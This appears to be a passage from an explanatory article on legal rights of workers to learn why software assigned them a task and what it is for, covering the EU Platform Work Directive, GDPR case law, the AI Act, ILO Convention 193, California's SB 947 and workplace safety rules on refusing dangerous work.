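| The system's main parameters and their relative importance | The kinds of decision that software takes or supports | By the first working day, before changes to working conditions, and on request |
| A spoken or written explanation | Any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports | Without undue delay |
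| A written statement of reasons | Restricting, suspending or closing an account, refusing payment, or changing an essential part of the contract | By the day the decision takes effect |
| A written reply to a request for review | Any of the decisions above that the worker disputes | Within two weeks |

The Directive's definition of an automated decision-making system includes software that affects people's access to assignments, their pay or their safety. So a courier who keeps losing jobs to newcomers can ask why, and the platform has to answer in plain language. The couriers in Ballymena had this question, but the Directive doesn't cover them because Northern Ireland is outside the EU.

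The platform must also name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the "facts, circumstances and reasons" behind a decision. This person needs the training and authority to do the job. If a decision has violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation.

Under the Directive, the people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform can't dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, they must evaluate how the software's decisions affect people, but the platform doesn't have to hold a task until one of them approves it. A human has to make the decision only when the platform restricts, suspends or ends someone's account or contract, or does something equally damaging.

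The Directive's safety rules cover only people with an employment relationship. Platforms must assess the risks that their software creates for these workers' health, take preventive measures and avoid putting undue pressure on them. A self-employed courier who is assigned a dangerous delivery can demand an explanation but can't rely on these rules.

### Could "why?" include "what for?"

Suppose a platform covered by the Directive had sent a worker to walk in circles in front of Porto City Hall. The worker asks for an explanation, and the platform replies that he was the nearest person available.

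His lawyer could argue that this is incomplete because the reasons that led to the assignment include the customer's goal, without which there would have been nothing to assign. The platform's lawyer could answer that the right concerns the decision to choose this worker, and that the software never received the customer's goal.

The platform seems to have the better argument. The Directive requires platforms to disclose the data and parameters behind automated decisions, and the parameters' importance, but not the purpose of tasks. It requires them to disclose the aim of any automated monitoring, so the drafters required a purpose where they wanted one. Courts have not had time to settle the question because the national laws were due only on 2 December 2026.

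Even a worker who won this argument might get the explanation too late. The platform must give it without undue delay, but doesn't have to give it before the worker does the task.

### Four countries on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to implement the Directive, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of it into law, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions fear some countries will weaken their existing labour laws.

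*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published the day before the deadline, counted only three countries and did not include Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The main provisions of the Czech draft law should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026).

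The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A courier in Berlin has to wait for a German law and meanwhile rely mainly on data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in passing such laws. Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers.

### What courts accept as an explanation

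The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to all employers. It restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they seriously affect a person, and it entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about a mobile phone contract. An operator had refused a customer the €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. Dun & Bradstreet would not explain the result properly, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

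The Court held that the company had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company might do this by telling her how different data would have changed the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court reasoned that people can't use their right to challenge such decisions if they don't understand them.

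This ruling covers several of the tests for an adequate reason. The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, and the rule against raw formulas would exclude the thirty lines of sensor weights. The suggestion about different data resembles a contrastive explanation.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on software that manages workers, in lawsuits that drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that the software had not decided alone because its staff had reviewed these cases. The court found that in key cases the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown that the staff had any real influence on the outcome.

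The court also held that software which allocates rides or sets fares can affect drivers seriously enough to trigger the right to an explanation, since drivers' income depends on these decisions. The companies didn't have to publish their algorithms, but they had to tell drivers the main factors behind a decision and the role these played, so that drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful. The court rejected the companies' claim that trade secrets justified withholding this information.

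Regulators can also act even if drivers don't sue. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

These rulings help workers ask why they were chosen for a task, but not what the task is for. A driver already knows that a ride is for taking a passenger somewhere. The technician could use the GDPR to ask how the app used her location and qualifications, if it had chosen her without human involvement and the choice affected her seriously. But the GDPR gives her no right to learn the condition of pump 3, because that isn't information about her.

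The Court of Justice's standard also depends on how much the software decides by itself. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that a company may fall outside the GDPR's restriction if a person takes part in the decision, even if the software's recommendation strongly influenced them. A supervisor who presses "confirm" on every task could weaken a worker's right to an explanation while adding almost no protection. The Amsterdam ruling limits this by requiring the person's role to be more than symbolic.

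### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, classifies AI software as high-risk if employers use it to "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics." The classification covers the whole system, so a routine delivery and the valve job would get the same treatment if the same software assigned both.

It isn't clear that the valve software would qualify. An app that sent the job to whichever technician had refused the fewest tasks would be using that technician's behaviour, but one that sent it to the nearest person with the right certificate might not be. How dangerous the task is doesn't matter under this heading, although the Act has a separate category for safety components in critical infrastructure.

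For high-risk systems, the Act requires the following:

- Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Employers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before they start using such a system at work.
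- Someone who suffers a serious adverse decision based on the system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The last of these rights covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that the person thinks have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. An order to close a valve might qualify if it put the technician in danger, but she could ask about the decision only after somebody had made it. The right also doesn't cover systems classed as high-risk only because they are safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water or electricity supply.

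Most of these rules do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as managing workers, until 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, until 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk category, so it presumably has little effect before those duties start.

### ILO Convention 193

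In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, adopted the first treaty specifically on platform work. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) reproduces the treaty's main articles and reports that it was adopted by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. De Stefano advised the workers' side during the negotiations, so his readings of disputed wording may be more generous to workers than a court's.

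Article 13 requires platforms to inform people, before they start work, that automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work, and how far these systems affect their conditions or access to work. Article 15 lets workers request two things:

- a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work
- a review, as appropriate, of decisions to withhold money they are owed, suspend or deactivate their account, or end their engagement

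Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in both. Although the text doesn't say so explicitly, De Stefano interprets this to mean that a person must be able to examine the facts, listen to the worker and reverse the decision, because software that applies the same logic to the same data would not provide a real review.

The Convention's right to an explanation covers fewer decisions than the EU Directive's, which applies to any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports. Under the Convention, a courier who got a pointless but harmless errand would probably have no right to an explanation. According to Bot Populi, the Convention also doesn't require platforms to disclose the objectives built into their algorithms, and it leaves out several transparency provisions that were in a draft recommendation.

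The Convention may also not cover marketplaces where AI agents hire people. De Stefano argues that it excludes job boards that only carry advertisements. RentAHuman also handles payment, but the Convention covers only platforms that use automated decision-making systems. If a customer's own AI agent chooses the worker and writes the task, RentAHuman could argue that its software made no decision. In that case, there might be nobody who owes the worker an explanation.

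The treaty can't yet bind anyone, because ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, and this one was only six months old in December 2026. In September, unions in Mauritius were still urging their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Simet and Bacciarelli made the same appeal to EU governments in December.

Even then, the Convention would not protect workers outside platforms. A Wolters Kluwer article cites a 2025 survey of 6,047 managers, which found that 90% of managers in the United States and an average of 79% in the European countries surveyed worked in firms with at least one algorithmic management tool. The article argues that workers in these firms face similar problems to platform workers and that the Convention could serve as a model for protecting them. It also accepts that some of the rules may not suit ordinary workplaces,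 which may already have their own appeal procedures.

### California's SB 947

California's legislature passed SB 947 on 31 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, his last day to act on it. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions wanted a package of nine AI bills, including SB 947, and that Newsom signed seven of them.

The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers ordinary employers as well as platforms, but its main duties concern only discipline and dismissal. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives the text:

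- An employer can't discipline or dismiss someone on the basis of software alone.
- If it relied primarily on software, a human must corroborate the decision with other evidence or with the data behind the software's output.
- The employee must receive a written notice that names a human contact.
- The employee can ask for a meaningful description of her own data that the software used.

Andon Market's dismissal of the worker in August 2026 would have been a good test of SB 947. If the lab had relied primarily on Luna's recommendation, it would have had to check the lateness against other evidence, such as the shift records, and tell the worker it had done so. The lab could have argued that it relied primarily on its own judgement, but it would have had to prove this once someone had shown that software was used in the decision.

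Earlier versions of the law would have given workers a copy of their data from the past 12 months, covered the deactivation of accounts, and let workers sue for damages. The final law gives employees only a description of their data and leaves enforcement to state officials and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

The law does not entitle an employee to ask why she got a task or what it is for. Its most useful provision for the technician may be a general ban on using automated systems to break workplace safety laws. If one of those laws requires the employer to explain a hazard, the employer must still explain it when sending the instruction through an app.

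Another law that Newsom signed the same day protects the right of doctors and other licensed health workers to use their own professional judgement when AI tools are involved in patient care, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). The law does not give plant technicians this right.

### Safety rules that require a purpose

Some older rules on dangerous work require much more than the new laws on algorithms. These three come from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA):

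| Type of work | What the employer must put in writing | What workers must be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a dangerous confined space, such as a tank | A permit with the purpose of the entry, its hazards, its permitted duration and the supervisor who authorised it | The contents of the permit, before they go in |
| Servicing equipment that could start up or release stored energy | A procedure that sets out its scope, purpose and authorisation | The hazards and the purpose of the procedure, through training |
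| Changing a process that involves large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals | The technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it | What is changing, before the changed process starts up |

The rule on confined spaces comes closest to a legal right to know a task's purpose. Its stated reason for showing workers the permit is to let them confirm that the preparations are complete. The rule therefore applies the checkability test before workers are in danger.

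The valve job probably falls under one of the other two rules. Before a crew replaces a seal, the plant has to isolate the pump so that water or energy can't reach them. The written procedure must state its purpose, but that purpose could be general, such as preventing injury during servicing, and need not mention pump 3. Silencing an alarm for 40 minutes could count as a temporary change to a chemical process. In that case the employer would need a documented technical basis and time limit, both of which are missing from the technician's phone.

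Employers in the EU have a broader duty to tell workers about hazards. A 1989 workplace safety directive requires them to give workers all the necessary information about the risks of each type of job and the measures that protect against them, and the Platform Work Directive leaves this duty in place. Under the 1989 directive, a technician told to shut a valve is entitled to learn that a heat exchanger could overheat and injure someone, but not necessarily why anyone wants the valve shut.

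These rules contain little about AI. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) researches workplace hazards and advises employers, but can't issue binding rules. In a 2024 journal article, NIOSH director John Howard and Paul Schulte proposed five ways to manage AI's risks so that only trustworthy AI controls workplace machinery and processes. A plant that followed this approach could assess an opaque planning system as a possible hazard before installing it, as it would a new machine. A technician who wanted to challenge a particular task would still have to rely on OSHA's rules.

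### Refusing an unexplained task

In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation that protects such refusals.

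The regulation protects an employee from punishment under these conditions:

- She refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
- A reasonable person in her circumstances would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through the usual channels, such as an inspection.
- Where possible, she has asked her employer to correct the danger, and the employer hasn't done so.

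The law doesn't protect a worker who refuses a task only because nobody explained it. A picker who refused to fetch a box because nobody had told him what was in it would have no protection unless something suggested that the box was dangerous. But what a worker doesn't know can affect what a reasonable person in her position would conclude. The technician knows that the pipe carries cooling water and that the instruction would disable the alarm. If she asks what protects the equipment while the alarm is off and gets no answer, her fear becomes more reasonable, and having asked also helps her meet the last condition.

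She would still be taking a risk by refusing. The Supreme Court warned that an employee who refuses could be dismissed or reprimanded if a court later finds that she acted unreasonably or in bad faith. She has to decide from one sentence on a phone, without the piping diagrams and maintenance plan that her employer has.

Another difficulty is that the danger may be to someone else. The US regulation protects employees who refuse to expose themselves to danger, but the technician may be far from the reactor. Article 5 of the ILO Convention similarly lets platform workers leave a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to their own life or health. The 1989 EU directive goes further by protecting workers who can't reach their superior and take appropriate steps against serious and imminent danger to themselves or others, unless they act carelessly. In Ontario, Canada,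 many workers can refuse to operate equipment that is likely to endanger a colleague.

Ontario also requires that, while an inspector investigates a refusal, the employer can't give the job to another worker without telling that worker that somebody refused it and why. An app that passed the valve job to the next technician without this information would break the rule. To comply, it would need to attach the refusal and the reason for it to the task, along with the purpose and the permit.

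A right to refuse does little to protect workers if they expect to lose income for using it. Simet and Bacciarelli describe Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. De Stefano argues that the ban on "undue consequences" in the ILO Convention also covers penalties from automated systems. On that reading, a platform would have to ensure that its software doesn't treat a refusal for safety reasons like any other rejected job.

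Putting unexplained high-risk tasks on hold would relieve workers of much of this burden. The technician would not have to prove that her fear was reasonable, because the task would stay on hold until the requester gave a reason. None of these laws requires such a hold for every unexplained task, but an employer can adopt one.

### Employers' objections

Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company can't decide this for itself but must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. The Platform Work Directive similarly lets national courts order platforms to disclose confidential evidence, with measures to protect it. These procedures can resolve a dispute over a suspended account, but they are far too slow for a technician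 who has been told to close a valve. Someone she trusts would need to have seen the task's secret purpose in advance.

Cost is a better objection to broad rules than to narrow ones. In 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 7, the predecessor of SB 947, complaining that it "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools," as quoted by HR Dive. SB 7 would have required employers to give notice before using automated systems for most employment decisions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It would also have restricted the use of these systems in scheduling, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. Even the narrower SB 947 met opposition from employers, including a coalition that the California Hospital Association had joined, according to the association's *Bill Tracker*.

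The objection is partly right, because a written explanation for every item in a warehouse would be expensive and protect almost nobody. But employers already write down the purpose of entering a tank, because few jobs involve this and mistakes can kill. A law could require the same for software-assigned tasks that disable an alarm or another safeguard, and exempt takeaway deliveries.

Employers also worry that people will game a system once they know its rules. If Uber revealed exactly which patterns it treats as signs of fraud, dishonest drivers could avoid them. That risk is a good reason to keep some details from drivers while letting a regulator see them, but a much weaker reason to hide what a task is for. A courier who learns how an app ranks couriers might change his behaviour to get more orders, but a technician gains no similar advantage from learning that a crew is replacing a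 seal.

There is also a dispute about who should make the rules. *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, reports that the Convention's provisions on automated management were very heavily contested, partly because they arguably took the ILO beyond labour standards and into technological ones. De Stefano replies that systems which allocate work and trigger penalties can't count as merely technical tools. On that view, moving a supervisor's decisions into software doesn't take them outside labour law.
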